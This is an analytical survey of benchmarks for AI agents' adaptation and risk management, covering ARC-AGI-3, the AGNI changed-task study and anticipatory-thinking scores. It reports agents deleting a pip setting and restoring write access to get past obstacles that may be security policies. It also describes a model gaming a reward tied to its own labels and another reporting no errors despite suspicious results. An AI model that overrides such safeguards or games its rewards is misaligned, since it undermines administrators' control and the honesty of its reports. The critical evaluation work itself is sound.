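ARC Prize treats risk as part of efficiency, arguing in its technical report that an agent that takes fewer actions is exposed to fewer hazards. This is true of some hazards, but a failed attempt lowers the score only through the actions it wastes. In games with an undo, a mistake can waste as few as two actions. The first level of the public game ls20 gives the player three lives, so an early death adds little more than the actions needed to try again.

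Suppose people need 40 actions to finish a level that contains an unfamiliar red tile. A careful agent spends ten actions watching what happens to other objects that touch the tile, and finishes in 50. A reckless agent steps on the tile, dies, starts again and finishes after 45 actions in total. The careful agent scores 64% for the level and the reckless one scores 79%. Dying may be a sensible way to learn what a tile does in a game, but a booking agent that learned the same way would buy a ticket to find out what a button does.

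The formula can even favour gambling. If people need 10 actions for a level, an agent that always takes 20 scores 25%. An agent that takes 12 actions half the time and 28 the other half also averages 20 actions, but scores 41% on average. The models don't know how ARC Prize scores them, so they can't gamble to raise their scores, but a developer choosing between these two agents by score would still pick the second. Reporting the number of lives lost alongside the score would help, although it would matter more in games where failure has serious consequences, such as the dungeon games that other researchers have proposed as tests of risk management.

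### Scores and the software around the model

ARC Prize scores general-purpose models separately from agents built for the test. These are some of its official scores for general-purpose models, in per cent:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | With provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | – |
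| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results that the foundation released on December 4. Tufa Labs won the separate competition, where agents must run offline on limited hardware, with 72.56%. The $700,000 prize for a score of 100% remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another competition agent, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent tests its guesses with short series of actions and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. A third leaderboard lists developers' self-reported results, which ARC Prize doesn't normally check.

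The two score columns in the table differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

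Chollet replied that providers may use general settings available to all their customers, but not software made for the benchmark, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It keeps the standard harness so that it can test every provider's model the same way, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with whatever notes the AI chooses to write.

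GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the standard score depends heavily on note-taking. With the memory features, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort. Without them, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its reply, which the standard harness keeps. The second column is more relevant for forecasting how an agent will do in a product that preserves its memory, but the scores there are already close to the maximum.

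### Text grids and public games

Models read the grid as thousands of numbers rather than as the coloured picture people see, so their low scores might reflect trouble reading it. The technical report describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the others. On a version of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, although the grid format was the same. However, the Duke harness let the model analyse its past observations with programs, which may have made the grids easier to read and so weakens the evidence that the format wasn't the problem. The near-perfect scores since September are better evidence that the format no longer limits the strongest models.

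The same experiment also provides evidence about tuning to the public games. On bp35, which wasn't among the three games the researchers had worked with, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the Duke harness. ARC Prize concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to new ones. But tr87 wasn't among the three either, and the harness helped there, so it did help with at least one new game, though not reliably.

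Scores on the public games can mislead, so ARC Prize leaves them off its official leaderboard. It released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 99% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program. When a game scored below 80, they replayed it with a second model and kept the better result.

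Even if the test games are private, a developer who knows the format can generate thousands of similar games for training. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. The official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but outsiders can't see everything that went into a commercial model's training.

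### Evidence from outside the games

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) wrote that earlier versions of the test had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs", including reasoning models and coding agents. The technical report supports this by noting that scores on those versions rose as such systems arrived. This is evidence about the progress of the whole field, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring of two agents available at the same time does better at other work.

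No published study appears to have tested whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict performance outside games. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory features. A score that high therefore doesn't guarantee competent office work. The scores could still rank models correctly by how well they do such work, but six models would be too few to settle whether they do.

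## Computer tasks in which one assumption is broken

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into a game it knows nothing about. In ordinary computer work, an agent's mistakes often come from expecting a computer to work like the many similar ones it saw in training. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that an agent could already complete and changed one thing that a successful solution depended on. Their agents work in a terminal, where they type text commands and read the output. The tasks include summarising log files, repairing software and setting up a server, and a program checks the results.

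### How to break an assumption

Suppose an agent has to produce a file, and it succeeds by saving the file in a folder called /workspace. The instructions never said the folder was writable, but the agent assumed it was. If the folder becomes read-only, the same commands fail, but the agent can still complete the task by restoring write access before saving the file.

Singh and colleagues find such changes with an automated pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every stage:

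1. Record successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If every attempt fails, AGNI drops the task.
2. Extract an assumption. GPT-5.5 reads the runs and a reference solution, and lists what they rely on that the instructions don't guarantee. An assumption can concern what the agent will see, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the system responds.
3. Break the assumption. GPT-5.5 alters the computer's setup and writes a new reference solution. The instructions and the conditions for success stay the same.
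4. Check the result. The old reference solution must fail and the new one must work. GPT-5.5 then attempts the changed task eight times and must succeed at least once. AGNI discards the task if any successful run shows no sign of adapting, or if any run tries to cheat.

The last step is meant to prevent an agent from succeeding without noticing the change, as could happen in the Monopoly trials. The assumptions come from GPT-5.5's runs, so other models might not have made them. But depending on the model and task set, 91% to 99% of runs on the changed tasks used the altered component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

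One changed task blocks nohup, a command that keeps a program running in the background. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, hit the same error in two runs. In one run, it read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In the other, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup, and failed.

Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the log files use a different text encoding, so a plain search for "ERROR" finds nothing. GPT-5.5 described the zero counts as suspicious but repeated the search and reported that there were no errors. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts.

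### How much success the agents lost

Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be an agent's success rate on the original tasks and $P_{\text{novel}}$ its rate on the changed ones. $P_{\text{disc}}$ is its rate on the changed tasks when the instructions disclose the change but give no advice on handling it. Singh and colleagues calculate the adaptation gap, the disclosure gain and the recovery fraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

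For example, an agent might complete 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones, and 70% of the changed ones after disclosure. Its adaptation gap would be 30 points, its disclosure gain 20 points, and its recovery fraction two thirds.

They tested seven models with the same harness, five times on each task. The tasks come from three existing collections, with 140 pairs of original and changed tasks in ET-eval, 118 in TB-Lite and 87 in TB-2. These are the success rates in per cent:

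| Model | ET-eval: original | ET-eval: changed | TB-Lite: original | TB-Lite: changed | TB-2: original | TB-2: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
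| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. The average gap was 30.7 points on ET-eval, 26.0 on TB-Lite and 16.5 on TB-2.

Two similar gaps can mean very different proportional losses, depending on the starting scores. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3 has a gap of 14.3 points and Kimi-2.6 has a gap of 12.4, but Mistral lost two thirds of its successes and Kimi lost only a sixth.

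The gap also ranks models less consistently across task sets than the changed score (the success rate on changed tasks) does. Between any two task sets, the rank correlation is 0.93 to 0.96 for the changed score but only 0.57 to 0.79 for the gap. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) The changed score is therefore the better single number to report.

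### Does the original score predict the changed score?

Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict adaptation, citing reversals in the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original ET-eval tasks (94.5% vs. 89.4%) but lower on the changed tasks (61.9% vs. 74.2%). GPT-OSS-120B likewise scored higher than Grok-4.20 on the original tasks (78.6% vs. 71.9%) but lower on the changed ones (29.4% vs. 35.5%).

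Yet across all seven models, the ranking on the original tasks predicts the ranking on the changed tasks fairly well. The rank correlation is about 0.79 on ET-eval, which is barely significant at the 5% level with seven models. It is 0.89 on TB-2, and the two rankings are identical on TB-Lite.

Both findings can hold because the models fall into two groups. On ET-eval, four models completed at least 89% of the original tasks and at least 61% of the changed ones. The other three completed at most 79% and 36%, respectively. The original score separates these groups, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Within the top four, however, the rank correlation is zero. Their original scores span less than eight points near the ceiling, where small differences mean little. On TB-Lite, the same four models range from 65.0% to 93.2%, and their order stays the same after the change.

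A developer can use the original ET-eval score to rule out weak models, but not to choose among strong ones. The score also predicts the size of the loss only roughly. A straight line fitted to the seven pairs of original and changed ET-eval scores overestimates GPT-OSS-120B's changed score by 15 points and underestimates DeepSeek's by 12, even though the fit included both models.

The changed tasks might still add predictive information beyond the ordinary scores. One way to check is to use each set of scores to predict how the models rank on the changed TB-2 tasks. The original ET-eval scores have a rank correlation of 0.86 with that ranking, and the changed ET-eval scores have a correlation of 0.96. But the original TB-Lite scores also have a correlation of 0.96, so a harder ordinary test would have predicted this ranking just as well. With seven models, the difference between 0.86 and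 0.96 is a few swapped places.

The reversals also depend on how much reasoning each model did before acting. GPT-5.4-mini ran at high effort, while DeepSeek ran with reasoning switched off. At low effort, GPT-5.4-mini completed 85.4% of the original tasks, fewer than DeepSeek, so their reversal disappeared. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B completed 35.3% of the changed tasks, level with Grok. More reasoning usually helped, but Kimi-2.6 dropped from 74.7% of the changed tasks at medium effort to 70.8% at high effort.

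### Recognising a change and finding its cause

Telling the agents about the change closed 71.7% of the gap on ET-eval on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The rest of the gap comes from tasks that are harder even when the agent knows about the change.

It would be natural to conclude that the agents mostly fail to notice the change. To check this, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the runs by the stage the agent had reached. A change is observed when evidence of it appears on the screen, and recognised when the agent treats that evidence as unexpected. It is diagnosed when the agent identifies what is different well enough to respond, and the strategy is revised when a new method gets past the obstacle. Here are the percentages of runs that reached the later stages for two of the models:

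| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 47.1 |

Grok and GPT-5.5 recognised the change equally often, but Grok identified the cause much less often. Grok also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. This helps explain why disclosure is so effective, since a description of the change gives the model the cause as well as a warning.

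Diagnosis was also associated with success. When Grok revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 96% and 68%. Part of this difference may arise because changes that are easier to handle are also easier to diagnose. The labelling model also knew whether each run had succeeded, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on evidence from the run.

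Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a similar gap between seeing and using information. They placed ready-made solutions in terminal tasks. Agents came across these solutions in 79% to 81% of runs but used them in only 37% to 50% of those runs. This is weaker evidence of poor adaptation, because an agent may avoid a ready-made solution if using it looks like cheating.

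Changes that produce no error message seem to be especially hard for agents. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that return an error with tools that return plausible but wrong data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked, 49% when a tool gave an error once, and 6% when a tool gave wrong data once. When the prompt warned of possible failures, it completed 76% of the tasks with an error but only 28% of those with wrong data.

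### Training on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs. Training on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success rate from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original ET-eval tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed ones, which widened the gap from 29 to 46 points. Training instead on 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each raised the rates to 59.8% and 29.5%, a gap of 30 points.

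The test tasks were new to the model, but AGNI had made the changes in both the training and test sets. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kinds of changes AGNI makes, just as the Monopoly teams could learn their testers' habits. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from another source, success on the changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Since good runs tend to include a diagnosis, Singh and colleagues also tried to train the model to diagnose. They had it label every command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Training with these labels and rewards for success alone raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. They then added a reward for new fixes that followed a diagnosis or revision. The model labelled a command as diagnosing or revising soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1% and the share of commands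 that failed rose from 17% to 41%. The reward depended on the labels and the pattern of commands, not on whether the diagnosis was correct. An evaluator who counted the diagnoses of any agent trained to produce them would also not be measuring whether they were correct.

### How AGNI's choice of tasks affects the scores

AGNI includes only changes that break a known solution, so its average gap of 30.7 points is larger than the loss to expect from a typical software update. If, for example, one update in ten contained such a change, the average loss per update would be about 3 points.

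GPT-5.5's own score is difficult to interpret. The screening favours it by keeping only changed tasks that it solved at least once, but the changes also put it at a disadvantage because they target assumptions from its own runs. The net effect is unknown. Because of the screening, the test also can't measure how agents cope with changes too hard for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken.

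To select a mixture of easy and hard changes, Singh and colleagues sorted the candidates partly by how much each one lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model. This may have given extra weight to changes that happen to lower GPT-5.4-mini's scores, and so exaggerated its reversal with DeepSeek.

GPT-5.5 also rated how plausibly each of the 345 final changes could occur in practice, and gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

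Each task contains a single change, made before the agent starts. The agent has never used the original computer, so the test doesn't show whether it would notice a change in a familiar environment. *TimeWarp* has the same limitation.

### Changes during a run and over many versions

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a hidden rule without notice in the middle of a run. The agent makes a series of decisions under the rule, which it can investigate with test cases. The six models that had learned something lost 27 points on average immediately after the change, and by the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of the runs that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. The four best models ranked in the same order for identifying what had changed as for making good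 decisions. Detection and winning were almost unrelated in Monopoly, but here every decision depends on the rule, so an agent can't do well for long without noticing the change.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) turned 89 terminal tasks into chains of four or five versions, each keeping the changes from the one before. Eight models completed an average of 43.6% of the versions but only 21.5% of the chains from start to finish. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 completed more versions than Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8% to 53.8%) but fewer whole chains (31.8% to 39.3%). A company that needs one workflow to keep working after every update might prefer Gemini.

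Agents can do worse when they remember earlier versions of an environment. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents records or summaries of their work on earlier versions of an online shop. Most agents then made fewer calls to the shop's tools but completed no more of their work, and some completed less. Without such records, GPT-5 went from 8 tool calls per task in the original shop to 21 after tools had been removed, while its success fell from 56% to 45%. Li and colleagues generated new tasks for each version, which AGNI does not do, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the fall.

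Only one of these tests includes a comparison with real software versions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, had a language model modify 123 servers that provide tools to AI agents, over five rounds. Three models began with almost the same score out of 10, and then diverged. Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 historical versions of real servers:

| Model | Score before simulated changes | Score after five rounds | Fall | Fall on real historical versions |
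|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Results from the simulated changes correctly predicted that Opus would be the steadiest model on real versions, which the starting scores could not have done. Predictive validity requires this kind of evidence, but here it covers only three models. The real comparison also went from current servers to older ones, so some of the drop in performance may come from functions that the older versions lacked.

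### Obstacles that may be there for a reason

AGNI rewards an agent for getting past an obstacle, whether or not it should. An administrator may have made a folder read-only to protect its contents, but restoring write access counts as a successful adaptation. The blocked nohup command returned the message "Operation not permitted", which on a company's computer could reflect a policy.

In another task, the agent has to repair pip, a program that installs Python packages. The change stops pip from searching the package index by adding a line to a system file. In the successful run, GPT-OSS-120B deleted the line. A company might use the same setting to keep out unapproved software, and deleting it there would create a security risk.

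Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions, and they want evaluations to cover behaviour as well as outcomes. But their own test gives the agent nobody to consult, so an agent that stopped to ask before deleting the line would score zero, just like one that never found it.

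## Scoring an agent on the risks it foresees

An agent that stops before deleting a security setting may have seen a danger, or it may be stuck. A test that records only whether the task got done can't distinguish these cases. Psychologists call this kind of foresight anticipatory thinking and have tried to measure it in people. Klein, Snowden and Chew define it in *Anticipatory Thinking* as imagining how unexpected events may affect plans and practices. In their account, people do it when they suspect that the margin for error has become too small or a weakness has been exposed.

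### Preparing for more than the likeliest outcome

Psychologists use "anticipatory thinking" to mean looking for outcomes worth preparing for, including unlikely ones, rather than trying to predict what will happen. In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, the slides for a talk to the US National Academies, Klein (2018) says to flag events that pose a high threat, which need not be the most predictable. He thinks it is misguided to try to improve intelligence analysts' anticipatory thinking by grading their forecasts or by using artificial intelligence.

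Suppose an airline's website processes 95% of payments normally but freezes after charging the card in the other 5%. One booking agent expects every payment to work, and pays again if the page freezes. It buys an unwanted $400 ticket in one booking out of 20, an average loss of $20 per booking. A second agent also expects every payment to work, but it notes the reservation number first and looks it up if the page freezes. Both agents' predictions are right 95% of the time, but only the second avoids the loss.

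*Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* (Geden, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes three forms of anticipatory thinking. In prospective branching, a person starts from the present and asks what could follow. In backcasting, the person starts from a particular future, such as one where a passenger is stranded in Lisbon, and works back to the signs that would have given warning. In retrospective branching, the person asks which unknown past events could have led to the present. For instance, when a payment page freezes, the airline may or may not have already charged the card.

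### ANTA, a test for people

Geden and colleagues wanted a quick test of this skill that would work in any field. In their anticipatory thinking assessment (ANTA), participants read a statement about the future and write down uncertain events and the impact of each. If the topic is how to feed 8.5 billion people in 2030, a participant might give a large war as the event and the destruction of farmland by modern weapons as its impact. The two scored topics were how smart-home technology will affect older adults in ten years, and how much leisure time people will have by then and how they will use it.

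The 210 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. They had ten minutes per topic and wrote about 24 pairs on each. Three raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 for uniqueness, specificity (the amount of detail) and remoteness (how creatively the pair links event and impact). Only each person's two best answers on each scale count, so listing ordinary possibilities doesn't lower these scores. A fourth measure, diversity, is the number of categories the answers cover, such as health, cost and law. The ANTA score is the average of all four. Diversity varied about three times as much between people as the other measures, so unless the researchers rescaled it before averaging, it accounts for about half the variation in the final score.

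ANTA scores correlated at 0.53 with divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas, which the researchers measured with tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for an object. Scores correlated at 0.39 with convergent thinking, measured by a verbal reasoning test. They were almost unrelated to loneliness and well-being, as the researchers had expected. The researchers take this pattern as evidence that ANTA measures what it should. However, the 0.53 correlation may partly reflect the scoring, because raters graded the ANTA and divergent-thinking answers by similar standards of originality. A software error also left the reasoning test without its three-minute limit.

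None of the four measures accounts for how likely a risk is or how much harm it would do. If most participants write that some older people won't be able to use the devices, that answer gets a low mark for uniqueness, even though it may be the problem most worth preparing for. ANTA also tests only whether participants can imagine risks, not whether they can choose which ones to act on. A language model can list varied possibilities very quickly, so it might score well without being good at choosing.

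It is unknown whether people with high ANTA scores manage risks better at work. Geden and colleagues leave it to future research to compare ANTA scores with professional analysts' job performance.

### A score for an agent's plan

Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Anticipatory Thinking*, propose a method for software agents that includes acting on the risks. They illustrate it with NBeacons, a simulated grid in which an agent walks to beacons and switches them on. After any action, the wind may blow the agent five squares to the west. If it passes over a sandpit on the way, it gets stuck and needs three actions to dig itself out. The agent first makes an ordinary plan and then examines the plan in three steps:

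1. Find the weak points. For each condition the plan relies on, the agent counts how many steps need it and how many times anything makes it true. All eight moves in the example need the agent to be free to move, and only the starting situation guarantees that.
2. Find events that could exploit them. The agent searches everything it knows can happen for effects that would cancel the condition. The wind can do so whenever a sandpit lies within five squares to the west, which is the case after each of the first four moves.
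3. Add protective actions. The agent buys a grappling hook and packs it, at a cost of two actions. With the hook it can leave a sandpit in one action.

A booking plan has weak points of the same kind. The agent logs in only once, but every later step may depend on that login. If so, an expired session would halt all the remaining steps. Saving the passenger's details before searching for flights would limit the damage.

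Let $N$ be the number of threatening events the agent identifies and $M$ the number it protects itself against. Let $C$ be the cost of the protective actions, and $B$ the total impact of the events they protect against. In this simplified notation, the score for a plan is

$$A = \frac{M}{N} \times \left(1 - \frac{C}{B}\right)$$

The agent identified four gusts of wind and protected itself against all four. The hook cost two actions, and four sandpits at three actions each make 12, so the score is

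$$A = \frac{4}{4} \times \left(1 - \frac{2}{12}\right) = 0.83$$

This overstates the hook's benefit. Leaving a sandpit with the hook still takes one action, so the hook saves two actions per sandpit and eight in total. The score should be $1 - 2/8$, or 0.75. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer define the expected benefit as the reduction in action costs, which also gives eight.

### Missed risks and missing probabilities

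A more serious problem is that $N$ counts only the risks the agent identified. Imagine a world with ten real risks, each of which would cost three actions, and precautions that prevent the whole loss:

| Agent | Risks identified | Risks protected against | Cost of precautions | Loss prevented | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0.83 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 24 | 0.67 |

Agent B prevents twice as much loss as Agent A but gets the lower score. The formula doesn't penalize A for missing six of the ten risks, and B would have scored higher if it had stopped looking after the first few easy ones. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer write that good anticipatory thinking has high recall, meaning that the future that occurs is among those the agent considered. But their formula can't measure recall because it doesn't count the risks the agent missed.

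The formula contains no probabilities either. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer argue that an assessment shouldn't depend on which future comes to pass. This is reasonable, since insuring a house can be sensible even if it never burns down. But a score can meet this condition and still account for how likely each future was beforehand. If each of the four gusts has probability $q$, the hook saves $8q$ actions on average and takes two, so it saves more actions than it takes only if $q$ is above 25%. At 10%, the agent uses two actions to save an average of 0.8, and the formula still gives it a score of 0.83.

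Because the formula uses the ratio of cost to benefit, it favours low-cost precautions over more useful ones. For example, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 has a ratio term of 0.9 and a net benefit of 9, while one that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 has a ratio term of only 0.8 but a net benefit of 80.

The agent also supplies the numbers for its own score. If it overestimates the harm an event could do, both $B$ and the score go up. Singh and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a model for commands it had itself labelled as diagnoses. The agent searches only the events in its own world model, so the method can't reveal a danger missing from that world model, which is the main difficulty in an open-ended environment.

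A better score would start from a list of hazards that the tester draws up and keeps secret. Let hazard $h$ have probability $p_h$, and let it cause a loss of $L_h$ if the agent does nothing and $L'_h$ with the agent's actual precautions. If the precautions cost $C$, one possible score is

$$V = \frac{\sum_h p_h\,(L_h - L'_h) - C}{\sum_h p_h L_h}$$

Complete protection at no cost scores 1, doing nothing scores 0, and precautions that cost more than the losses they prevent score below 0. The grappling hook scores $(4 - 2)/6$, or 0.33, if each gust has a 50% chance of occurring, and $(0.8 - 2)/1.2$, or –1, if each has a 10% chance. The tester can estimate $L'_h$ by running the plan many times in a simulator, which also shows which precautions don't work. Missed hazards now lower the score, because they stay in the denominator.

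In an open-ended environment, the tester's list of hazards will be incomplete too. Two people who draw up lists separately can estimate how many hazards are missing from their combined list. If one finds eight hazards and the other six, with four in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Their combined list has ten, so about two are missing. This estimate assumes that each person is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the other has. People tend to overlook the same things, so the real number is probably higher.

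Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer left experiments to future work, so no results show whether higher-scoring agents suffer fewer losses. In a report on a symposium about anticipatory thinking, Amos-Binks wrote that the community still had to define success at it and work out how to measure it. Toyota Research Institute's *Anticipatory thinking in design* (2023) lists evaluation among three challenges for any anticipatory thinking software, and describes existing AI techniques as far from adequate for them.

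### Rare scenes and unfamiliar monsters

In *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) set out tests for environments with unknown risks. They compare existing AI systems to a home insurer, which covers a short list of familiar dangers, such as fire and flood, and has plenty of records for setting prices. A driverless car has no such list of dangers, and they mention cars that crashed because their vision software mistook concrete barriers for the horizon.

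Two of their challenges concern perception. For rare objects, testers would collect things that a system mislabelled in use and feed them to a generative model, which would produce similar cases, such as faded stop signs and odd shadow patterns. For rare scenes, the model would put common objects in strange places, such as a load of traffic lights on a truck. The car may recognise the truck and the lights correctly and still brake on a freeway because one of the lights is red.

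Another two challenges use *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a computer game in which the player explores about 100 levels of a randomly generated dungeon to fetch an orb. The game has more than 600 kinds of monster, many of which appear only at certain depths. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon. The long-term challenge is to prepare for a region before entering it, for example by finding protection against poison before going into the spiders' lair. The player also divides experience points among 33 skills, and may discover only hours later that the division was a mistake. The short-term challenge is to survive the next few moves by retreating, by fighting in a corridor where fewer monsters can attack at once, or by deciding whether to use up a life-saving item now.

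For the perception tests, Amos-Binks and colleagues claim that performance on a whole family of unusual tasks would show how competently a system manages risk, and would give insight into its future performance that isn't currently available. Their argument seems to need four premises:

1. A system can do well on a fixed benchmark by using rules that work only there.
2. A generator can produce a large family of unusual tasks that still obey the physics of the real world.
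3. A system can do well across the whole family only if it has a general ability to manage risk.
4. The same ability determines how the system copes with unusual situations it meets later.

The first premise is well supported. For example, *TimeWarp*'s agent succeeded less often when it met new page designs. The second is an engineering question that the proposal doesn't answer. Solving it is harder than producing strange pictures, because the tester also has to know the right response to each one.

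The third premise is doubtful because a system can learn patterns specific to one generator. For example, Singh and colleagues found that training on changed computer tasks helped much less with tasks from another source. A car maker with access to the scene generator could likewise train a car to ignore traffic lights on trucks without making it more careful in general.

The fourth premise matters most for prediction. The generator for rare objects starts from things that systems have already mislabelled, so its tasks are variations on past failures and may be of little use for predicting the first failure of a new kind. The claim that the insight isn't currently available is also a claim of incremental validity. To check it, researchers would need to score many perception systems on both the unusual family and an ordinary accuracy test, record the systems' errors on the road over the following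 year, and see whether adding the unusual family's scores to the accuracy scores predicts those errors better. The proposal reports no experiment. A later article, *The Anticipatory Paradigm*, argues for a paradigm shift in how researchers evaluate AI systems.

Even if the forecast improved, that wouldn't show that the test measures risk management. A car that correctly handles 90 of 100 strange scenes has a 90% success rate on difficult tasks. It may have handled them by recognising each object and reacting at once, without considering what might go wrong or taking precautions. That would be valuable in a car, but a tester should report it as robustness.

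### Dungeon games with permanent death

When death is permanent, as in the game *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, task success depends more on how an agent handles risk, because a dead character makes no further progress. The best bot described in *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as an Evaluation Domain for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), qw, won about 15% of games in a shorter version with a well-chosen character, and 1% in a longer version with a different character. It follows rules written by expert players and doesn't learn, so most of the foresight in its play comes from those players.

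Language models have made more headway in NetHack, an older dungeon game that also has permanent death. To win, a character has to descend more than 50 levels, which often takes tens of thousands of actions. Epoch AI's *BALROG* describes the usual benchmark, which scores an agent on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level it reaches. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark converts these levels into the share of human games that were won after reaching the same point.

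This score measures progress, which an agent can make recklessly. An agent that runs down every staircase it finds and dies on arrival still gets credit for the depth it reached. Most of the human players whose games the conversion is based on had survived long enough to reach that depth with decent equipment, so they had a much better chance of winning from there than the reckless agent does.

On the benchmark's public leaderboard, where agents have no tools and see only their last 16 observations, the highest score in a single game is 20.6%, by GPT-6 Astra. Fox and colleagues gave agents a log of everything that had happened and let them search it with code. Each agent played five games in a row and kept its log after each death. With GPT-5.6, the best score of the five averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same agent without the log. With the open model Kimi K3, the averages were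 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The highest score in any game was 40.8%.

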